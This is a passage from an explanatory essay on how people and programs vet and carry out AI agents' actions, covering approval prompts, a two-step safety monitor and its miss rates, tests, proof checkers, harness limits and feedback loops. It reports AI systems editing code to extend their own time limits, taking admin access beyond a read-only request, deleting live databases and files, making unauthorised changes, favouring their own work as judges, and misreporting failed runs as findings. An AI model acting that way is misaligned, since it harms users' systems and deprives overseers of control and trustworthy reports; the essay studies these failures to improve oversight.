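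The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But CORA seems to have been more accurate alone. Its accuracy works out to 87.5% on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources, although the physicians' 82.6% covers a somewhat larger set.

The dangerous cases are the 48 in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that checking for a convincing source, as many people do, can lead a vetter to give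 up a correct answer.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower rate among pathology experts, who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts dropped a correct judgment for a wrong suggestion 38 times, or about 7%. They replaced a wrong judgment with a correct one 29 times. Time pressure did not change this 7% rate but made the resulting errors larger.

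The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often the experts accepted wrong suggestions. Counted the same way, the physicians' rate is about 2% (17 of 736). But there were only 48 cases in which the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, and they deferred to CORA in 17 of them (35%). Measuring how well a vetter protects against harm requires the second kind of rate, but published rates are often of the first kind.

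Effort also affects whether people correct wrong answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An approval prompt similarly makes rejecting more work than approving. The engineer can approve by pressing a key, but to reject she has to work out what is wrong and usually explain it.

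One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance, whereas explanations can increase it unless they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem. The physicians in the CORA study had to answer first, which may partly explain why they resisted wrong advice much more often than the testers did. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive. However, an engineer who has to write her own command before seeing the chatbot's saves little time by asking.

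### Fixed rules and second models

The simplest replacement for a human vetter is a list of actions that are always allowed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, because they can't change anything. In auto mode it also allows edits to files inside the project, since the user can review and undo them through version control, while a model vets other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services.

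A rule applies the same way every time, and anyone can read it in advance. But it is based only on the form of an action. The shop could allow just the variant of the index command that doesn't block orders, and the agent could still use it to index the wrong column. A rule that allows any Python program allows whatever a Python program can do. Edits to project files are also exempt from vetting, so if an agent speeds up the checkout by removing the fraud check, the vetting model never examines the edit. Version control makes the change easy to undo, but somebody has to notice it first.

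A model can judge what an action would do and take account of what the user wanted. The version of auto mode that Anthropic describes in that article works in two steps. First, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on each action, erring toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. In both steps the model sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision.

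| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions missed (of 52 real ones) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a vetter that blocks one harmless action in twelve would interrupt the work constantly. The company advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

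Finished work is harder for a model to vet than a single command. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects, an AI agent that opens each piece of work in the proper application and decides whether a client would accept it. The developers tuned it on older models until it accepted about as many projects as human judges did, around 3%. When they tried it on newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of those from Anthropic's Opus 4.8, where people accepted 8.33%. People must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that it accepted.

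The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them. According to the Center for AI Safety, it fails because checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. Catching the fake bathroom picture requires opening the 3D project and inspecting the shapes, which an agent that can't reliably use the software won't do. Although this kind of review was unreliable as a final verdict, the work improved when one agent reviewed another's and sent it back for changes.

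Models also tend to favour their own work. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models rated their own writing and judgments above those of other models. Some of that could reflect real differences in quality, but *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* found that models preferred résumés they had written to human ones with content of equal quality. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the preference and sometimes increased it. If the shop asked a model to choose between its own repair and the engineer's equally good one, the model might well choose its own. The bias can extend to other models in the same family, so using a vetter from a different developer should help somewhat.

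Models can also misread their own results. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 round in which the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The 22% figure was accurate, so a vetter who only recomputed it would have approved the report.

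*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, in which none of the six models met the employee standard. Hong and colleagues had concluded from the October round that a person still has to evaluate models' work and fix each mistake.

### Tests and outside facts

A test runs the work and compares the result with one that somebody specified in advance. Unlike a model's judgment, the outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the work, and a program can repeat the test thousands of times a day. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers who oversee coding agents often assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which each check a small part of a program.

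The assumption is only as reliable as the tests. The engineer's careful goal for the shop required the account page to load in under one second and the number of orders to stay the same. An agent could pass both tests by removing every photo from the account page. It could also overwrite all the delivery addresses, and the order test would still pass because the number of orders would not change. If the agent writes the tests as well as the code, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both.

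Some errors are invisible to any vetter that reads only the answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give the example of a reference in a scientific paper. The authors, title, journal and year can look complete whether or not the cited work exists. Early in 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist. Their argument is short. Suppose two papers are identical on the page, but in one of them the reference is real and in the other it is invented:

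```
text of paper 1 = text of paper 2
so verdict(text of paper 1) = verdict(text of paper 2)
so one of the two verdicts is wrong
```

Adding more vetters doesn't help if they all read the same text. A person or a program has to search the literature. The same holds for the engineer's index command, which doesn't show whether the shop is open. A second model couldn't find that out by reading the command, but a program that looks up the opening hours could block it.

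### Proof checkers

Automated vetting is strongest in mathematics. In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, so neither a model's bias towards its own work nor a persuasive explanation can get an invalid step accepted.

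In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Fable 5.2 had produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, but few mathematicians could check all of it themselves. Because a computer can check a formal proof, nobody needs to read the steps to trust them.

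But somebody does need to read the statement. In Lean it could look like this, where ℕ stands for the whole numbers from zero up:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

If the author forgot to require that a be positive, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker would never accept a proof, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If a slip restricted n to multiples of 4, the checker would accept a short proof under the name of Fermat's Last Theorem, because Fermat settled that case in the seventeenth century with a short argument. If the author typed `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`, a one-line proof would be enough, because no number in ℕ is below zero and the statement would cover no cases.

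A proof checker settles whether the proof is valid, so a person only has to decide whether the formal statement is what she meant. This saves a lot of work when the statement is short. Anyone who knows a little algebra and some of Lean's notation can check it against the theorem in a few minutes, however long the proof is. There is more to check when the statement depends on pages of specialised definitions, since a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

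Programmers can use the same method on software by proving that a program meets a written specification. As Li and colleagues point out, formal verification takes that specification as given. For the shop, the engineer might start with "no update ever loses an order". She would then have to define what an order is, including whether a half-finished one counts, and decide whether an order that survives without its delivery address is lost. The checker can't detect what she leaves out of the specification. If she never mentions the fraud check, a version of the checkout without one can still pass.

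## Carrying out the answers

Once the engineer has approved the command that builds the index, she can paste it into the database herself or let a harness run it. PostgreSQL responds the same way in both cases. The harness saves her some typing, but whether anything is lost by using it depends on what else she was doing while she typed.

### The sniper robot

Sotala and Yampolskiy take an example from *Framing robot arms control* (2012) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Some robots try to detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. A soldier who has come to trust the robot is in effect carrying out its orders. Arming the robot later would only remove the formality of having a human pull the trigger.

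StrategyPage's *Robots Allowed to Point, But Not Shoot* (2007) describes several hundred sniper-detection systems already at work in Iraq, which had become more useful as manufacturers cut the number of false alarms. Fewer false alarms also give a soldier less reason to check the target himself. If he fires at every target the robot marks, he catches none of its mistakes, and the same people die as if the robot had fired. He protects people only by vetting the targets and rejecting some of the wrong ones, not by being the one who pulls the trigger.

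The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 supports the argument. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system seemed to show an attacking fighter jet. According to Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, most of the crew were reading data that correctly identified the plane, but none of the eighteen sailors and officers would question the system. Fleischman puts more of the blame on a software error that gave the airliner a tag that had belonged to a landing fighter less than an hour earlier. Still, the error killed people only because the crew acted on it.

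Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was in a similar position in 1983, when satellites reported incoming American missiles. *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons, describes how he trusted his instinct and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right: sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm. Putting a person between the warning and the weapon allowed both Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes to doubt the machine, but it didn't guarantee that they would, and only Petrov did.

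### What a slow hand is worth

Manual execution protects people, though mostly by accident. An engineer who runs a chatbot's database command by hand works slowly and reads the command a second time, if only to select it with the mouse. The chatbot can't reach the database without her because she has the password, and she can refuse to run the command.

The second reading and the refusal are also forms of vetting, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through, which suggests that people vet badly. Slowness and the missing password protect the shop even on a day when she approves everything, because they don't depend on her attention.

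Suppose the chatbot is helping an operator merge duplicate customer accounts and has matched them on the wrong field, so that each command merges the accounts of two different customers. Ten minutes later, a customer phones to ask why she can see a stranger's orders.

```
harmful steps before discovery = rate × delay

by hand, one command a minute:        1 × 10 =  10
by harness, sixty commands a minute: 60 × 10 = 600
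```

The engineer can probably sort out ten pairs of accounts in an afternoon. Six hundred pairs could take weeks.

The calculation understates how many wrong merges a harness can make, because it holds the delay fixed. Someone who runs each command herself sees each result and might notice the wrong name on the second or third merge. Once a harness does the work, she has no reason to stay at her desk. If she goes to lunch for an hour, a harness running the same sixty commands a minute will make 3,600 wrong merges.

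But slowness helps only when harm builds up over many steps. A command that deletes the orders table does all its damage at once, however slowly the operator typed it. A single command can also act on thousands of things. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

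Slowness also has drawbacks, which is why people give it up. Customers wait for a slow page while the engineer types. The drawbacks are more serious in combat, and Fleischman asks why an army would make a weapon wait for authorisation while its own soldiers are under threat. One compromise is to move the person from "in the loop", where she must order each strike, to "on the loop", where the machine acts and she can veto. Yale Scientific reports Wallach's objection that people are unlikely to keep up with the robot's speed. In the formula, the rate stays at machine speed, and the delay is short only if the person reacts quickly.

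### How a harness runs a command

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call the harness and its tools an agent's action layer. For the index, it could work like this:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, with the inputs that each tool accepts.
2. The model writes a structured call, which names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The harness checks the form of the call and, depending on its settings, submits it to a rule, a second model or a person for vetting.
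4. The harness runs the command under whatever account somebody set up for it.
5. The harness adds the output to the conversation, and the model writes its next call or a final answer.

The call in the second step might be:

```
{
  "tool": "run_sql",
  "database": "shop",
  "command": "CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY ON orders (customer_id)"
}
```

Until the fourth step, the model's output is only an answer, much like the one the engineer used to copy from the chat window. From then on, its possible effects depend on the account the harness runs under. If that is the engineer's own login, the model can do anything to the shop that she can, including things she would never consider doing.

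### Limits in place of the hand

Designers can restore some of the accidental protection on purpose. Passi and Singh list several ways to do so before an agent starts, such as restricting the folders and outside services it can reach, and setting budgets for computing time or tool calls. The main limits correspond roughly to what the engineer's hands used to provide:

| What manual execution provided | What can replace it | At the shop | What can still go wrong |
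|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot couldn't touch the live system | A sandbox, an environment closed off from everything else | The agent works on a copy of the database | The copy contains a link to the original |
| The engineer had the password | Restricted credentials | The agent's account can build indexes but can't delete orders | Someone left a stronger password on the same machine |
| She worked slowly | A cap on spending, time or the number of calls | The harness stops after 100 commands | The first command does all the damage |
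| She could pause before an irreversible step | Undo | Deleted data stays recoverable for two days | The agent has already emailed the customers |

A cap is the most direct substitute for slowness, because it bounds the number of harmful steps whatever the delay:

```
harmful steps ≤ the smaller of (rate × delay) and the cap
```

With a cap of 100 commands, the engineer can take an hour for lunch and come back to at most 100 wrong merges instead of 3,600. A spending cap similarly limits the losses from an agent that buys computing time or advertising.

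A cap has to sit in a program that the agent has no permission to edit, because the agent could otherwise change it. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its developers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

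Credentials need similar care, because an agent may ask for more access than the job requires. In another case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check caught the mismatch.

Anthropic also hands some actions back to people as a deliberate safeguard. Its automated check never approves sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However, users can remove much of this protection, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

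### Two deletions

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that a single request to Railway, which hosted the data, removed the database and the backups kept with it.

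The agent had found an access token, which works like a password, on a developer's machine. According to Railway (2026), the token was valid for a long time and covered the whole account. In Railway's report on the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that people who deleted data through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program through the software interface took effect at once. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to programs.

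Nobody vetted the request before it ran. Slower execution wouldn't have helped, because there was only one harmful step. But a person doing the job by hand would probably have used Railway's website, where she could have undone that step the next day. Railway had designed this safeguard for people, and the agent didn't go through the website.

The other case rests on one developer's Reddit post, since deleted, which TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September 2026. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Я щось зламав* ("I broke something", 2026) gives the details. The developer had told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files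 elsewhere.

While deleting the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the live files they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The other 48,218 were the developer's working files, which it deleted in 103 seconds. It also destroyed the project's file history. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

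The developer had asked for the right thing, and a vetter could easily have approved the deletion, since clearing out the copy was part of the job. But nobody was watching the deletion while it could still be stopped. The agent deleted an average of 468 live files a second, so stopping it after 20 seconds would have limited the loss to about 9,400. Few people watch a routine cleanup that closely, but a cap of 8,000 deletions would have allowed the planned ones and saved at least 40,000 working files.

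A proper sandbox would have saved all of them. Replit, another maker of coding agents, made a similar change after its agent deleted data from a live database in July 2025: it began automatically separating development databases from live ones, according to Fortune (2025).

A person might not have handled the 614 junctions any better. Someone in a hurry might have used a cleanup tool that follows junctions and lost the same files just as fast.

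### When execution drifts from the goal

The deletions were at least obvious afterwards. Passi and Singh studied less visible failures in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The model turns the goal into a plan, the action layer turns the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong.

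In one task, the laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off. It produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin of error, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. The team found the problem when they reviewed how it had got there:

```
intended: average the speed of each fly, then average across the flies
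done:     take the speed of one fly and use it for the whole group
```

That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer that looked just as tidy.

A person who carries out a method herself sees its steps, but when software carries it out, she gets the result without learning how it was produced unless she goes back to look. If a chatbot had only advised a biologist to let one fly represent the group, she would have had to write that step herself and would probably have refused.

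Going back over the record of an AI system's work can be slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the record was 7,230 words long.

The lead researcher on the fly project also described an error that someone glancing at the result would miss. Another task labels each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg is on the ground or in the air, using data from more than one file. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label is off by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. People make this mistake too, so doing the work by hand doesn't prevent it, but someone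 who moved the data herself would know where to look.

The team could narrow the gap by putting more of the method in the prompt. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, but a detailed prompt cost more to run. A detailed prompt also leaves the user with some of the work they wanted to hand over. These observations show how execution can drift, but they come from one laboratory and don't measure how often it happens.

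Passi and Singh conclude that designers should keep some deliberate friction, meaning points where a user can inspect, redirect or stop the work. The engineer's slow typing added friction to every command, even harmless ones, but a designer can limit it to the few that would be hard to undo.

### Software that hires people

On RentAHuman, a website that launched on 1 February 2026, the human only carries out tasks. AI agents can post the tasks, pick workers and pay them, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Workers list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job.

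RentAHuman's size is hard to judge. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports nearly 600,000 registered workers. But Landes's *Rent-a-Human* says that when the site claimed 70,000, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Landes also mentions a $40 job to pick up a parcel that drew 30 applicants but remained undone. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The company's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator describes live projects, including data collection for AI companies and a laundromat under AI management. None of these sources shows how many jobs people have finished for an agent, or how often a person had told the agent what to post.

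If the arrangement grows, some of the accidental protection will remain, because a courier is slow and can refuse. But the courier sees only one errand, while the engineer using a chatbot knows what the whole repair is for. Armstrong expected people to become suspicious after the second death on the planner's list. If the planner hired a different person for each step, most steps would look like parcel deliveries, and nobody would see a second death.

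Refusal also becomes weaker when there are many applicants. Suppose 30 people apply for a job that most of them would turn down on reflection, and each refuses with probability 0.9, independently of the others:

```
chance that all 30 refuse = 0.9^30 ≈ 0.04
```

An engineer who refuses to run a command stops it, at least until somebody replaces her. A courier who refuses an errand from an AI agent may only pass it to the next applicant, since the agent would find someone willing about 96 times out of 100. The courier may also have trouble finding out whose errand it is. As JURIST points out, no legal system recognises the AI that hired him as a person.

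## Observing results and feeding them back

After the index repair, the engineer typed the page's response time into the chat. This confirmed the diagnosis for the chatbot and showed the engineer that the command had done no obvious damage. If the page had slowed to ten seconds, reporting that would have let the chatbot correct its mistake, and the engineer would have had a reason to stop taking its advice.

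Reporting results therefore corrects the AI, which makes it more capable, and alerts the operator, which protects her. When a person types in the results, both happen, because she can't report a figure without seeing it. A harness can return a command's output to the model in a fraction of a second with nobody looking. The model still gets the correction, but nobody at the shop is alerted to problems unless someone sets up a separate alert.

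### Why an oracle needs to know what happened

The engineer might prefer to ask once, receive a complete plan and never report back. Acting on a plan fixed in advance is called an open loop. In a closed loop, she chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) has argued that open-loop plans can't handle a large and chaotic world. In his example, a biologist's choice of experiment depends on what the last one showed, so a complete plan would need a branch for every possible result. The planner would have to work out what each result would imply about biology, including results that never occur, while someone who reads the results as they arrive has to interpret only the real ones.

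The number of branches grows very quickly. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps, and after each step the page is faster, unchanged or broken:

```
branches in a complete plan:        3^20 = 3,486,784,401
answers if she reports each result: 20
```

At one branch a second, she would need about 110 years to read the plan.

Even a plan without branches drifts away from the facts if nobody checks it. Suppose the shop sells about 50 mugs a day, and a forecast of one day's sales is typically off by 7. Some forecasts are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel:

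```
typical error after n days = √n × one day's error
after 100 days             = 10 × 7 = 70 mugs
```

If somebody counts the mugs every evening and reports the number, the forecast of the next evening's stock is off by about 7 mugs. Errors grow with the square root of time only if they are random and independent. If one mug breaks every day and the plan ignores the breakage, the error grows in proportion to time and reaches 100 mugs after 100 days. Errors that compound grow faster still, and one that doubles at every step is about a million times larger after 20 steps.

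Soares concluded that asking an oracle for a hard plan can end in four ways. The oracle can find no plan or run out of time and memory, and in both cases it is useless. It can propose a plan that involves running another AI to react to events, in which case people have to be able to trust that AI. Or it can ask for observations as they come in and give one step at a time, and people may not understand the steps. He argued that calling this last kind of system an oracle only gives people false comfort.

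He also argued that no oracle could list all your chess moves before the game starts. Others in the discussion weren't convinced. One thought a good coach could write instructions that would beat a particular player at least once. Another pointed to general rules that apply in many positions, such as capturing toward the centre. A third possibility was a forcing line, a sequence of moves that leaves the opponent little choice. Someone tested this idea on Magnus Carlsen using records of past games. In one opening, each of Black's first six replies was the usual one between 55% and 100% of the time, but the chance of getting all six was only about 20%, and a typical game lasts much longer than six moves.

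Soares accepted that some chess plans could be compressed in this way. He had also conceded that a cure for cancer might come from an enormous amount of fast trial and error. But he knew of no task that looked this easy and was important enough to avert an AI catastrophe.

Rules help more when the next step depends on less of the history. The 3.5 billion branches are necessary only if every difference in the history requires a different response. If the right command depends only on the step number and the latest result, 58 instructions are enough, one for the first step and three for each of the other 19. Restarting a crashed server is probably like this, and engineers write such instructions down. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault usually depends on more of the history, because a reading that means little alone can be decisive when compared with one from an hour earlier.

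Soares's argument is strong for long and unfamiliar tasks but weak for routine ones. His conclusion about safety is less certain. The engineer's chatbot also works one step at a time from the results she reports, but she understood its index command well enough to reject the first version. Calling a system an "oracle" is falsely reassuring mainly when the operator can't follow the steps or has stopped trying to.

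### Feedback within a session

The engineer's report affects only the current conversation. The chatbot's weights, the numbers its training produced, stay the same, and a new conversation starts with no information about her slow page.

Histories of automating this kind of feedback usually start with *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), although models could already browse the web. In ReAct, a model alternates between reasoning in words, taking an action and reading the result. For factual questions, Google's PaLM-540B was given commands to search Wikipedia for an entry, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. A program ran each search and added the result to the model's text.

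The researchers compared this with the same model reasoning without looking anything up, and examined samples of the answers by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none with it. The ReAct model was more accurate at verifying claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly less accurate on questions that combined several facts (27.4% against 29.4%). In 23% of its failures on those questions, the search had returned nothing useful, and the model had trouble recovering. In others, it kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

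ReAct also beat systems trained on thousands of examples, by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. Those systems also received the results of their actions, so these gains came from adding reasoning.

In 2026 this loop is standard in coding agents. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness in OpenAI's Codex may run hundreds of commands before the model writes a message to the user. According to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026), the model mostly receives the text that the command printed, any error messages and an exit code, which is a number that indicates whether the command succeeded.

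Agents can now observe much more than printed text. Anthropic suggests that users write down how they would check a change themselves, so that Claude can do it. In its example for a web page, Claude opens the page in a browser, clicks the new button, compares screenshots from before and after, looks for new errors and measures the page's speed. If any step fails, Claude fixes the problem and starts the checks again. Anthropic also says that numerical checks are the easiest for Claude to use. These checks give the agent better feedback, and the user can read the same results but is not required to.

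### What a scripted observer misses

A program returns the readings that somebody told it to take. At the shop, a harness could run the speed test, count the orders and report that both were fine while other things went wrong:

| What changed | What the harness returns | How the engineer might find out |
|---|---|---|
| The account page loads in a third of a second | A passing speed test | She sees the same reading |
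| The new index has nearly filled the disk | Nothing, unless somebody added a disk reading | She notices the disk graph next to the speed graph |
| The product photos have gone from the account page | A passing speed test, with a better time | She opens the page |
| The checkout no longer checks for fraud | Passing tests, if none covers fraud | The bank asks about a series of stolen cards |

She wouldn't find all of these, since she too may look only at the response time. But she can notice things nobody thought to put on the list, and customers and banks know how to reach her by phone with complaints that won't appear in the output of any command.

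Side effects of this kind are common even when the task succeeds. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks. The models made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal. A harness that checked only the goal would therefore have missed unauthorised changes in about one in eight of the runs it counted as successes. Ambiguous requests carried the highest risk, but unauthorised changes also occurred in 8.4% of runs on unambiguous tasks that contained some other trap. They were more frequent when one piece of data depended on another or when the work involved several connected tools.

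The benchmark could detect these changes because its designers had specified for every task what the agent was allowed to alter. The shop could likewise compare its whole database before and after a repair, but customers keep placing orders in the meantime, so the comparison would include thousands of legitimate changes. Someone would have to write rules to separate those from the agent's changes, and the rules would cover only the kinds of damage their author had imagined.

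Programmers run into a similar problem with automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to fix real faults. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgments. Their reasons, which included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program, were feedback that the tests had not provided. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. METR also points out that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

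A test can also miss the fault that a repair was supposed to fix. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a change meant to close a security hole can pass every existing test and leave the hole open. The harness then reports that the tests passed, and the agent stops working on the problem.

More readings help only if somebody chooses them for the purpose. A harness needs readings closely related to the goal, such as page speed, to correct the agent. To warn the engineer, it needs readings that should stay the same whatever the agent is doing, such as free disk space, refund requests and the share of orders that the fraud check stops. It also has to send these readings to her, because an agent that receives a warning about the disk may treat it as one more obstacle and delete something to make room.

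### When results become training data

Developers can also use results to train a model, which changes the answers everyone gets afterwards. This works well if the answers had no part in causing the results, but if they did, the model is learning from the effects of its own answers.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank's model estimates that a borrower is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make a default more likely. The bank keeps retraining the model on the latest results because its predictions seem to go out of date.

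For illustration, suppose the share of borrowers in some group who default is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the forecast, and the bank's first forecast is 0.1:

```
outcome = 0.1 + 0.8 × forecast

round    forecast    outcome
1        0.100       0.180
2        0.180       0.244
3        0.244       0.295
...
limit    0.500       0.500
```

Each round, the bank finds that its forecast was too low and replaces it with the latest default rate. The forecast reaches about 0.46 after ten updates and approaches 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy there would find nothing wrong, even though half the borrowers default. If the bank had forecast no defaults and charged accordingly, 10% would have defaulted.

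*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more general version. When the outcome is α + β × forecast, with β between −1 and 1, retraining brings the forecast to α/(1 − β), which in the example is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Hardt calls α, which doesn't depend on the model, the stable signal. If two groups of borrowers differ only in α, and β is 0.8 as in the example, retraining keeps them in the right order but makes both look five times as risky as they would be under a forecast of zero.

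Hardt also shows that the operator can measure the influence, β, from three forecasts in a row. The forecast rose first by 0.080 and then by 0.064, so β is 0.064/0.080 = 0.8. This works only if nothing else changed in the meantime, so a recession between two rounds would spoil the estimate.

Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining switches the forecast between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar could happen if a traffic app reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it. If the app then learns to predict a jam there, drivers stay away and the road is clear again.

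Some forecasts are made to help prevent what they predict, such as doctors' predictions of illness, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions. If a warning leads to treatment and the patient stays well, a model trained on that result without a record of the treatment would learn to classify such patients as low-risk.

In all these cases, the model is merely trained on the latest results and has no aim of changing them. A powerful oracle that understood its own influence could do worse. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. The loan example shows why. Count each default as 1 and each repaid loan as 0, and score the oracle by its average squared error, where lower is better:

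| Forecast | Share who default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The 50% forecast is the only one that comes true, but it gets the worst score of any forecast. An oracle that maximised its score would announce either that nobody will default or that everybody will, and the first forecast scores no higher than the second.

### Resetting the oracle

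The operator can reset an oracle after each answer so that it doesn't benefit from the answer's effects. The operator erases whatever the oracle stored while answering, and the next question goes to an identical copy. The reward also has to be episodic, or the oracle could still gain by spreading a plan over several answers.

A reset oracle, however, can't learn from results. The chatbot needed the engineer's reason for turning down the first index command. A reset copy would lack that reason and recommend the same command again. At step 15 of a long repair, it would have no record of the previous 14 steps. Resetting suits single questions, such as when the disk will fill up, but rules out the long tasks for which Soares thought feedback essential.

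The operator can get around this by including the history in each new question, but that also undoes much of the reset. Codex works this way. According to Bolin, each request is stateless, meaning it doesn't rely on the server having kept earlier ones. The harness resends the whole conversation each time, so the model has everything it had before, including its own text. When the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

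The engineer could instead write a short summary of the facts before each question. That would keep out anything an earlier copy of the chatbot had written for a later one to read, and it would require her to understand what had happened so far. It would also take much of the time the chatbot saves her.

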